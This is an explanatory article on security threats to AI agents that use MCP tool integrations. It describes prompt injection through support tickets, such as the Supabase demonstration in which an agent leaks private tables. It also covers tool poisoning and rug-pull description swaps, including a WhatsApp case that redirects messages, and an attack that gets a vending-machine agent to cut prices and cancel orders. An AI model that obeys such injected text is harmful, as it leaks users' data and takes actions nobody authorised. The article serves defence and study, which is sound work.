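# Security threats to AI agent tool integrations and how deployment changes the order of defences

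## How does an AI agent use outside tools, and whom does it trust?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it call tools and act on the results. A language model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can read a file, query a database or send a message. A tool integration is the connection through which an agent discovers and calls an outside function or data source. Many large AI products now build these connections on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

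A tool call passes through several programs, which may come from different authors and run on different owners' machines. In security engineering, one party trusts another when its safety depends on the other behaving well, even if nobody has checked that it does. Who trusts whom changes with the deployment. A database tool on a developer's laptop can expose that developer's files, while the same tool in a service with a thousand business customers can expose one customer's records to another. The two deployments therefore need to prioritise different defences.

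### From plugins to a shared protocol

Developers connected models to outside software before MCP existed. In 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, which let a developer describe functions to a model. The model could return a function's name and arguments, and the developer's code ran the function. ChatGPT plugins, released the same year, let outside companies connect their services to ChatGPT. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that each plugin had a fixed list of permitted operations, ran on its provider's servers rather than the user's machine, and had to pass a review before it appeared in the plugin store. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

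Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a connector for one vendor's system did not work with another's. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented MCP as the solution to needing a custom integration for every new data source. Connecting five AI applications to twenty tools could require up to a hundred connectors, but twenty-five implementations are enough if each application and each tool implements a common protocol once.

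Li and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of the change. An MCP server, the program that offers tools, may run on the user's computer with the same access as the user. People often install servers straight from a source-code repository, and nobody has to review them first. Without the store review that plugin users could rely on, MCP users depend on whoever chose the server, which on a personal computer is usually the user.

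Anthropic donated the protocol in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to a Linux Foundation statement in The Stack, a technology news site, no member can steer the work alone, and the projects' maintainers and steering committees make the technical decisions. This governance covers the specification but not the thousands of servers that other people write.

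Use of MCP has grown quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the protocol's lead maintainers, reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, against a little over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a poor count of users, since automated build systems fetch the same package many times, but tool calls have also risen. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's directory for its Claude models listed over 950 servers in July and that millions of people used them every day.

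### Host, client and server

Support staff at a hypothetical company use an AI assistant with three tools: one reads support tickets, one queries the customer database and one sends email. A staff member tells the assistant to answer ticket 512, in which a customer asks what happened to her refund.

The application the staff member types into is the host. It passes text to the language model and receives the model's output. The host contains clients, which are connectors that each link to exactly one server. If a separate server provides each of the three tools, the host runs three clients. The servers connect to the ticketing system, the database and the email provider, which are the outside services that hold the data or do the work. "Server" refers to a program's role, so the program may run in a distant data centre or on the staff member's own laptop.

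The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns most security duties to the host. The host controls which connections exist, handles user consent and enforces security policy. Servers should receive only the information they need. The full conversation stays with the host, and one server should not be able to look into another.

This separation between servers does not extend to the model. A model works from its context, which is all the text available to it at a given moment, and the host assembles that context from every source. A ticket, a customer's record and the staff member's request can end up side by side in it. The protocol does not specify how an application manages this material, so the company depends on the host's maker to manage it well.

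### One tool call from start to finish

Before the model can use a tool, it needs the tool's definition in its context. Each client asks its server for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, an input schema that formally states which arguments the tool accepts, and usually a description in ordinary language. The host then adds these definitions to the context. The model cannot see the code behind a tool, so it chooses based on the server author's account of what the tool does. Definitions may also include annotations, such as a label saying that a tool only reads data. Under the Model Context Protocol specification for tools, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, the host's maker, an administrator or the user has to decide which servers to trust.

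The staff member's request now goes to the model together with the definitions. The model's output names the ticket-reading tool and gives 512 as the argument. This output is only text, and nothing happens outside the model until the host acts on it. MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can select a tool the user hasn't named. Under the specification, a person should always be able to refuse a call. In documents of this kind, "should" marks a strong recommendation rather than a requirement, so a host can omit the confirmation step and still conform. If the host does ask for confirmation, the staff member relies on it to display the call accurately and to stop when the answer is no.

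If the call goes ahead, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server. The server must validate the inputs and apply its own access controls. It receives the call without the conversation that led to it. This protects the user's privacy, but the server cannot determine why the model made the call and relies on the host for that. The server then contacts the ticketing system, usually with its own password, key or token. The ticketing system receives the request from a properly authorised program and relies on the server to have checked on whose behalf it was made.

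The answer returns by the same route. The ticketing system returns the ticket, the server packs it into a result, and the client passes the result to the host, which adds it to the context. The specification recommends that clients validate results before they reach the model. Validation can confirm a result's format, but the text of ticket 512 comes from a customer whom nobody at the company has vetted. That text is now in the same context as the staff member's instructions.

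The loop then repeats. The model takes the customer's address from the ticket and produces a call to the database tool, then drafts a reply from the database record and produces a call to the email tool. Each result shapes the next call. Unlike the first two calls, the third sends information out of the company, and nobody can take it back. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no further call.

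Besides tools, servers can offer resources and prompts. A resource is data that the host can fetch for the model to read, such as the company's refund policy. A prompt, in MCP's narrow sense, is a reusable template that a user can select, such as a standard form for summarising a ticket. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta in which servers can also supply skills, which are written guidance on how to carry out longer pieces of work. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), skills update with the server and users have nothing separate to install. This is convenient, but a company that accepts a server's skills relies on the server's maker for guidance on how to do the work as well as for data.

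### Two ways to carry the messages

MCP defines two standard transports, or ways of moving messages between client and server. In the stdio transport, the client launches the server as a process on the same computer. The two exchange messages without a network, through the server's standard input and output, the basic text channels that operating systems give every program. The server usually runs with the privileges of the user who started the host, so it can open whatever that user can.

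The HTTP transport sends each message as an ordinary web request to a single address. The server there can run anywhere and answer many clients. Since a revision in July 2026, every request has carried all the information the server needs to process it, which makes it easier to spread traffic over many machines. Because a caller may not be the local user, the server must verify who is calling and what that caller may do.

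### Access tokens

MCP uses OAuth for this evidence. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a user allow one program to act at another service without giving that program a password. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization rules apply to HTTP connections. A stdio server instead takes its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts.

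If the ticket server is remote, the client first directs the staff member to an authorization server, which might be the company's sign-in system. The authorization server confirms who she is, requests her consent where necessary, and issues an access token. The token is a string of characters that the client attaches to every later request, and the ticket server checks it before acting. Anyone who steals the token can make requests that look legitimate, so the rules recommend that tokens expire soon after issue.

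A token has a scope and an intended audience. The scope is a named permission, such as reading tickets, which need not include deleting them. A server may also use scopes to shorten its list of tools, so that a client with only read permission never receives the definition of a delete tool. The intended audience is the server for which the authorization server issued the token. The client must name that server when it requests the token, and the server must check that the token was meant for it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security requirements keep both rules. The database server should therefore reject a token issued for the ticket server. The ticket server also must not forward the client's token to the ticketing system behind it; it needs a separate credential for that step.

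A valid token shows that someone granted the client a permission, but not that the staff member wanted this particular email sent to this address. The model still chooses which call to make, and OAuth does not check how the model made that choice.

### Three deployment patterns

How much each of these dependencies matters varies from one installation to the next. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) offers a way to sort them. The coalition, CoSAI for short, is an industry project under the standards body OASIS, and its governing board approved the document in January 2026. Three facts separate one deployment from another in its account:

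- who wrote the server: the organisation itself, an open-source project or another outside party
- where the server runs: on the user's machine, on internal infrastructure or in an external cloud
- what the server can reach: local files, company systems or outside services

CoSAI then describes three common patterns. A "tenant" in their names is a customer or organisation whose data must stay separate from that of others using the same service.

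| Pattern | Arrangement | Transport | The support assistant as an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-local | Client and server share one computer | stdio or HTTP | An employee runs the assistant and its three servers on a laptop |
| Single-tenant remote | The client connects to a hosted server that serves one organisation | HTTP | The company hosts a database server for its own support staff |
| Multi-tenant | Clients from many organisations connect to one shared server | HTTP | The ticketing vendor runs one server for all its business customers |

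In the all-local pattern, security depends entirely on the condition of one computer, and the employee trusts each server's author with whatever her account can open. A single-tenant remote server moves the server's code off her machine. The company then relies on the security of its cloud infrastructure and on authentication between client and server, which CoSAI treats as necessary to establish a trust boundary. With a multi-tenant server, the company also relies on the provider to keep its tickets separate from other customers' tickets, and it can rarely inspect how the provider does this.

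Each pattern describes a connection, so one assistant can combine all three. The support assistant might send email through a local program, query a database server that the company hosts, and read tickets from the vendor's shared server. The pattern alone also doesn't determine all three of CoSAI's facts. Two all-local servers may differ greatly in risk if the company wrote one and limited it to a single folder, while an employee downloaded the other from a stranger's repository and gave it access to her whole home directory.

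Deployments also differ in whether a person supervises the agent, which CoSAI treats separately from its three facts. A full description of the deployment setting therefore covers where a server runs, who wrote it, who shares it, what it can reach and whether anyone supervises the agent. Supervision is easily lost because hosts generally let users switch off the confirmation prompt. A staff member who handles ticket 512 at her desk can read the draft and stop the email, but if the company lets the assistant clear the queue overnight, the email goes out before anyone has seen it.

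## How can text returned by a tool redirect an agent?

A customer can type anything into a support form. Ticket 512 might contain a question about a refund, followed by an instruction to whatever software reads it. If the model follows that instruction as though the staff member had written it, the customer has carried out a prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction from its user or operator. He and Zharmagambetov (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that emails, documents and code repositories can all carry such text to an agent, and the agent's behaviour can change without the user noticing.

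### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Ordinary software can keep data and instructions apart. When a program looks up a customer in a database, it can send the query and the customer's name separately. The database parses the query before it uses the name, so it treats the name as data even if the name contains a database command. This holds for every possible input.

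A language model predicts what comes next from its whole context, in which the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the tool results form one sequence. Markers show where the user's words end and a tool result begins. In training, the model learns to give the operator's and the user's words more authority than a tool's output, a ranking that developers call the instruction hierarchy. No separate code enforces this ranking. The model follows it most of the time, but an attacker looks for wording that makes the model break it.

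Agents are useful largely because they act on what they read, so developers can't solve this by having the model disregard every request that arrives through a tool. A customer who asks for her refund to go to a new card is making a legitimate request. The company's refund policy, which the host may fetch as a resource, is full of instructions that the assistant should follow. Whether a sentence should influence the agent depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the agent often can't tell either from the wording.

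Misleading text can do more harm when a model has tools, because the model's output can be a call that the host carries out. A chatbot without tools can produce a misleading answer, but a person reads it and may reject it. Because each tool result shapes the next call, one sentence in the first result can affect everything the agent does afterwards. The attacker doesn't have to be present, since the text can sit in a ticket or a shared document for weeks until an agent reads it. Misleading instructions can also reach the model in a tool's description, before the agent has called anything.

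The same problem exists outside MCP. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) attributes it to how language models interact with tools, and applies this explanation to any connection through which a model can repeatedly fetch or change data.

### The Supabase support-ticket demonstration

In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis published a demonstration in which a support ticket led a developer's agent to disclose private records from a database provided by Supabase. The case is well documented because Supabase, outside commentators and other vendors all wrote about it.

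Pomerium, which sells access-control software, describes three people in the scenario, each with different access. A customer uses a public form and can only create a ticket and add messages to it. A support worker can read and reply to tickets but cannot open the sensitive tables. A developer uses Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which connects to the database through Supabase's MCP server. The agent's connection uses an administrative account that can run any query on any table.

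The database limits the first two people through row-level security, rules that set which rows each account may read or change. The administrative account is exempt from these rules.

The demonstration then runs as follows:

1. The customer files a ticket that contains instructions meant for an AI agent.
2. The developer asks the agent to show the latest tickets, which is a routine request.
3. The agent fetches the ticket, and its text enters the model's context.
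4. The model follows the customer's instructions and calls the database tool to read a private table.
5. The agent writes what it found into the ticket's message thread, where the customer can read it.

The customer uses only the form, and the agent uses only permissions that the developer gave it, so nobody breaks into the database. The customer's account has almost no authority and the agent's account has full authority, but the boundary between them fails when the customer's text directs the agent. Pomerium calls this a confused deputy, the standard term for a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

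Supabase disputed the claim, made in public discussion, that MCP bypasses row-level security. It said that row-level security stays fully enforced and that the server in the demonstration ran at a higher privilege. Both statements can be true, but the second matters more here because row-level security does not protect data from an agent that connects with an account its rules do not cover.

The demonstration shows that this kind of theft was possible, but not how often it happens. In September 2025 Supabase said there had been no reported incident of a customer losing data through MCP. Even so, the company's security writer gave up his first response, which was to argue about the configuration. He observed that many people who build software with AI assistance work directly on the live database and have no security team to object.

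### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, explained the case using three conditions he had described a month earlier. An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it reads untrusted text, can access private data and can send information to the attacker. General Analysis had found all three in a single MCP server. The ticket contained the untrusted text, the administrative account gave the agent access to the private tables, and the agent could send data out through the ticket thread.

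Theft requires all of these, so removing any one stops it. If the developer's agent never reads customer messages, the customer cannot direct it. If the agent works on a copy of the database with invented records, it can disclose only those. If the agent cannot write anywhere the customer can see, the customer does not receive what it reads. Supabase chose to remove the private data. Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records of real customers, and to use a development or anonymised copy instead.

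Removing a condition is hard because the conditions apply to the whole agent, not to a single tool. Supabase's server has a read-only mode, which would have kept the agent from writing to the ticket thread, but Supabase still treats prompt injection as the main concern in that mode. One likely reason is that the same host may also run a tool that sends email or opens web pages, and either could be used to send the data out.

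The support assistant from the first section meets all three conditions, one through each of its tools for tickets, customer records and email. The company should restrict the database tool to the record of the customer who filed the ticket, so that the assistant has no one else's information to send. Letting the assistant email only that customer would not help, because the customer may be the attacker.

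The three conditions apply only to data theft. An agent can also do a great deal of damage without disclosing anything, and an attacker then needs only untrusted text and a tool that can change something. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test of an automated attacker against an AI agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. No private data left the system. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the account.

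A support assistant that cannot reach the customer database could still close the wrong tickets or promise a refund that nobody approved, so a company that has removed one of the three conditions must still check what the agent can change.

### Training models to resist injected instructions

Developers can also make the model itself less likely to follow injected text. The main method is adversarial training, which exposes the model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them.

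OpenAI's version uses a second model, GPT-Red, as the attacker. Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defending models earn one when they resist the attack and complete the user's original task. Both sides train at the same time, so GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks as the defenders improve. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, the model family it released in mid-2026. It does not release GPT-Red.

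The second half of the defender's reward is meant to discourage excessive refusals, since a model that refused to act on anything it read would be very hard to redirect but also useless. OpenAI tested for this problem with general capability measures and tasks designed to expose unnecessary refusals, and found ordinary capabilities unaffected. Training GPT-Red took computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk text.

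The gains are large, but they differ by the route the attack takes. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the operator's instructions, while in an indirect one, the instructions arrive in outside material, as in ticket 512. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. Indirect attacks, the kind that matter for tools, were therefore about 75 times as likely to work. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, failed slightly less often than Sol on the indirect tests, at 3.32% and 2.94%, so a larger model is not necessarily safer.

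OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's account of its safety tests on the new model, reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests, one of which covered function calling, because recent models score close to the maximum.

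Another of OpenAI's tests for Astra resembles the ticket case more closely. Researchers gave the model a browsing task in an environment that included a simulated message board with posts urging the reader to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none.

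It is less clear how far this resistance extends beyond the attacks used in training. On a separate benchmark of indirect injections maintained by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, Astra's failure rate was about a third of Sol's, compared with one-eighteenth on OpenAI's own tests. The two tests count failures differently, since Gray Swan's figure covers up to 15 attempts, but converting both results to a rate per attempt still gives only a three- to fourfold improvement. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI's tests come from the same family of attackers as the training, and the model learned most about the attacks it was trained against.

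### Classifiers that screen what the model reads

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that estimates how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. The host can run it on every tool result before the result enters the context. If the score passes a threshold, the host can block the text, remove the suspicious part or ask the user what to do. Some systems also check the model's proposed actions.

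After the ticket demonstration, Supabase tried classifiers. It also wrapped query results in warnings that the model should not follow any commands in the results, and tested those warnings on weaker models that were easier to mislead. Both measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic's figures for its models with and without "safeguards" show a similar pattern. Safeguards are protections that operate around the model, often classifiers. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 was tested as a coding agent, an automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them, a reduction of about 70%. Safeguards helped less when the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen. VentureBeat also reports that they lowered the attacker's chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6%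 to 57.1%.

False alarms are the main drawback of a classifier. Because hostile text is rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose the support assistant reads 10,000 tool results a day and ten of them contain injections. A classifier that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would catch nine injections but also flag about 100 harmless results, so about eleven in every twelve alarms would be false. Staff who see that many false alarms are likely to start approving everything. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false alarms but let more real injections through.

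These numbers are invented to show the trade-off, but developers face it with other classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes filters meant to stop people from misusing the model for hacking. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests. Injections are especially hard to classify at a support desk, where genuine customers also write in urgent language and ask the company to do things.

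Like the model it protects, a classifier learned from examples, so an attacker who can observe its decisions can search for wording that it lets through. A company therefore cannot treat it as a fixed barrier like the one that separates a database query from a customer's name. The classifier still helps, because the attacker must find text that gets past it and also redirects the model.

### Injection results in 2026

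Until late 2025, researchers often tested defences against fixed collections of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that this was misleading, because attackers who adapted their methods to each defence got past most of those in the study, including ones that had previously looked strong. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Developers have since published far more detailed measurements, often using adaptive attackers, which are people or programs that observe how an attempt fails and revise the next one.

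In a large public competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios covering tool calls, coding and computer use. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

Testing with human attackers may also understate the risk from a strong automated attacker. When OpenAI set the automated attacker GPT-Red and human testers against the older GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%.

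The table gives the main results for individual models released in 2026. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported the figures for Claude Opus 5. "Screen control" means the agent operates a computer by looking at the display and using the mouse and keyboard.

| Model | Test | Attacker | Attempts | Attacks succeed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | Adaptive | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
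| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no safeguards | Adaptive | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | Adaptive | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Automated | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 fixed attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Benchmark attacks | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
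| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | Adaptive | Several | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect tests | Automated | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 fixed attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Whether injected text redirects an agent depends as much on the kind of work as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in a constrained coding environment, but an attacker who kept trying usually succeeded when the same model operated a computer through its screen. SuperAlign, a security vendor, draws the same contrast from these results. A company buying an agent for its support desk can therefore learn little from how well the model resisted attacks in a coding test.

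Comparisons between different tests are also unreliable. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a worse coding figure in the table. The later test may have used a stronger attacker, or the later model may have been easier to attack, and we can't tell which from the two percentages. The gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the Gray Swan benchmark calls for the same caution, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have run different selections of its attacks. Each company's comparison with its own earlier model is more reliable. For Anthropic, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5.

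The most striking change is in the browser results. VentureBeat put the attack success rate for Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 at about 31% before safeguards, while with Opus 5 no attack worked in any of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists prompt injection among the areas of agent safety that improved most. Zero successes in 129 scenarios does not rule out failures. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of scenarios like these, a sample of 129 would show no successes about one time in twenty.

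Mythos 5.1, released in September, became Anthropic's most robust model on the external benchmark. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reported that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, and that in separate tests without production safeguards it refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated. Resisting injected text and refusing harmful users are different abilities, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

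Cheaper models have also improved. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. A company would probably choose this kind of model to clear a long queue of tickets, so its resistance may matter more in practice than that of the most capable model. These figures also go out of date quickly as new models are released. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and a company that updates its model needs new test results.

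### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

A success rate of 1% per attempt sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt is independent, meaning that its outcome has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them fail is the chance of one failure multiplied by itself once for each attempt. For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

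If *p* is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If an improved model makes each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same overall chance of success. This helps when each attempt takes the attacker time or money, but filing a support ticket takes almost none of either.

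Real attempts are not independent, and measured results show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. Independence would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. (That the second figure matches the result of the 1% calculation is a coincidence.)

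The shortfall arises largely because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune to a certain attack, and the attack succeeds 2% of the time on the other half. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker succeeds in only about 43% of the tasks, because repeated attempts don't help against the immune half. Repeating nearly the same text against the same model also tends to produce the same outcome. The formula then overstates the risk for a typical task and understates it for the vulnerable ones.

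An attacker, whether a person or a program, can learn from each failed attempt, which makes later attempts more likely to work. Repeated attempts can also help the defender, because a company that notices a run of strange tickets can block the sender or change its settings. Which side gains more depends on whether anyone is monitoring the tickets, and an automated support desk may have nobody doing so overnight.

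Attackers can also practise away from the target. He and Zharmagambetov found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several families of models. OpenAI's attacker refined its attack on the vending machine in a simulation and then used it against the real agent. Someone with access to the same model as the support assistant could practise on an imitation of it and then send the company a single ticket, so a limit on tickets per customer would do little to stop them.

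## How can a tool's description mislead an agent?

A server's author can mislead an agent by putting misleading instructions in a tool's name, description or input schema, which is called tool poisoning. The host adds this definition to the model's context before any tool has run, so the model may follow the instructions during unrelated work, even if it never calls that tool. By contrast, the instructions in ticket 512 could not affect the support assistant until it fetched the ticket.

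Suppose the company adds a third-party translation tool to its assistant. The tool's description is in the assistant's context during every request, along with those of the ticket, database and email tools, even though staff think of the tool as running only when a customer writes in French.

### Four published patterns

In the simplest pattern, the description explains the tool normally but also includes an instruction unrelated to the tool's job. The server's author is entitled to document the tool but not to direct the agent, and the model cannot reliably tell documentation from direction. The security company Trail of Bits showed in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) that a description alone could get a model to pass the user's conversation to an attacker.

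An input schema can mislead an agent in a similar way. It often includes a short explanation of each argument, which the model reads when it fills in a call, and that explanation can contain misleading text. The schema can also ask for information the tool doesn't need. A translator needs a text and a target language, so a field for the customer's account history would be a warning sign. Even an honest schema can be too loose. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) lists a recipient or web address field that accepts any value as a common developer mistake, because a misled model can then fill in an attacker's destination. Developers can fix this by making the server accept only approved destinations.

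A description can also affect how an agent uses a tool on another server. The host keeps the servers apart, but their tool descriptions end up in the same context. A translation tool's description could therefore contain instructions about how to address emails sent with another server's email tool.

In the fourth pattern, which security researchers call a rug pull, a server offers a harmless description and replaces it with a different one after the user approves it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, attributes this to the lack of any built-in check that a definition has not changed since the user approved it.

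An attacker can combine these patterns. Microsoft describes a finance team whose agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. An update changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. When an analyst next asks about a supplier, the agent collects thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them along with the bank check. The analyst receives a plausible answer, and every action stays within the agent's permissions. Microsoft says the techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of company agents, but it does not name any victims.

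### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025, Invariant Labs, which makes security software for agents, showed why approving tools one at a time can fail. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), its researchers connected an agent to two servers. One was trusted and could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

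1. The user installs the second server and approves its tool, which has a harmless description.
2. When the server next starts, it supplies a new description, and the host does not mention the change.
3. The new description contains instructions about the WhatsApp server's sending tool.
4. The user asks the agent to send a message, and the model changes the recipient and adds earlier conversations to the text.
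5. The host asks the user to confirm the message, and the user agrees.

The agent never called the fact tool, and nobody tampered with the WhatsApp server. Both approvals were reasonable given what the user could see. An approval covers what a tool may do when it runs, but this tool caused harm through its description, without running. To know to refuse it, the user would have had to consider how one tool's description might affect calls to another, and no dialog prompted them to do so.

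The user could have stopped the attack at the final confirmation, but the dialog made the attack hard to notice. It showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the added text was out of sight to the right of a short greeting. WhatsApp's encryption did not help because the agent could read the messages and chose where to send them. Invariant Labs pointed out that isolating the second server's code would not have helped either, because the attack worked through the model rather than through anything the code did on the computer.

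### MCPTox, the first large benchmark

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, made the first large measurement of how often such attacks work, using 45 working MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. In each of 1,348 test cases, they added a poisoned tool to a server's list, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which call it chose. They counted an attack as successful only when the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action.

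Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, altered one detail of a call the user had asked for, as in the WhatsApp case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time, so most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the added text.

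The benchmark's results understate the danger in one way and overstate it in another. Wang and colleagues scored an attack as failed if the model called the poisoned tool itself, because a user could notice that more easily. These cases made up about 19% of the failures they analysed, yet the description had still misled the model. They also recorded the model's chosen call without carrying it out, so the results don't exclude attacks that a confirmation prompt or permission check might have stopped.

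More capable models were often easier to mislead. Turning on the reasoning mode of one small model, Qwen3-8b, raised the attack's success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. The researchers attributed this to the attack exploiting a model's skill at following instructions.

They also moved attack texts written for tool results into descriptions, where almost none worked. In the other direction, text that Invariant Labs had written for a description failed in an incoming message until the researchers adapted it. A model's resistance to attacks in returned text is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to poisoned descriptions, and a company choosing a model needs test results for both.

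### Newer measurements

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested whether frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, add any protection of their own (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). They combined 12 configurations (eleven frameworks and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, 26 of which targeted the tool's description. For each test, they planted a fake secret in a folder, let the tool calls go ahead, and used a server to record any data that left.

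Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid tests. The secret reached the recording server in 12.1% of those successes, or about 2.8% of all valid tests. This lower figure understates the danger because half of the successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the calls but sent nothing onward. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained.

The choice of model affected success rates far more than the choice of framework did. Nine of the 12 configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, while the rates for individual models ran from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. No framework checked descriptions for misleading content, but two had lower rates for other reasons. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios that copied a legitimate tool's name, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing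 call.

Newer models did not always resist attacks better. Anthropic's latest models in the test all failed less than 2% of the time, against 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones, but Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model's written output identified the injection, but the model then made the harmful call anyway. A host should therefore not treat such a warning as a sign that the model has stopped.

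Hao and Tan tested three kinds of attack in 2,579 runs on four models, and counted an attack as successful only when records of the run confirmed a leak or an unauthorised action. Poisoned tool descriptions and schemas succeeded least often, in 22.6% of runs, compared with 34.5% for malicious servers and 38.7% for instructions hidden in images. The overall success rate was 31.9%.

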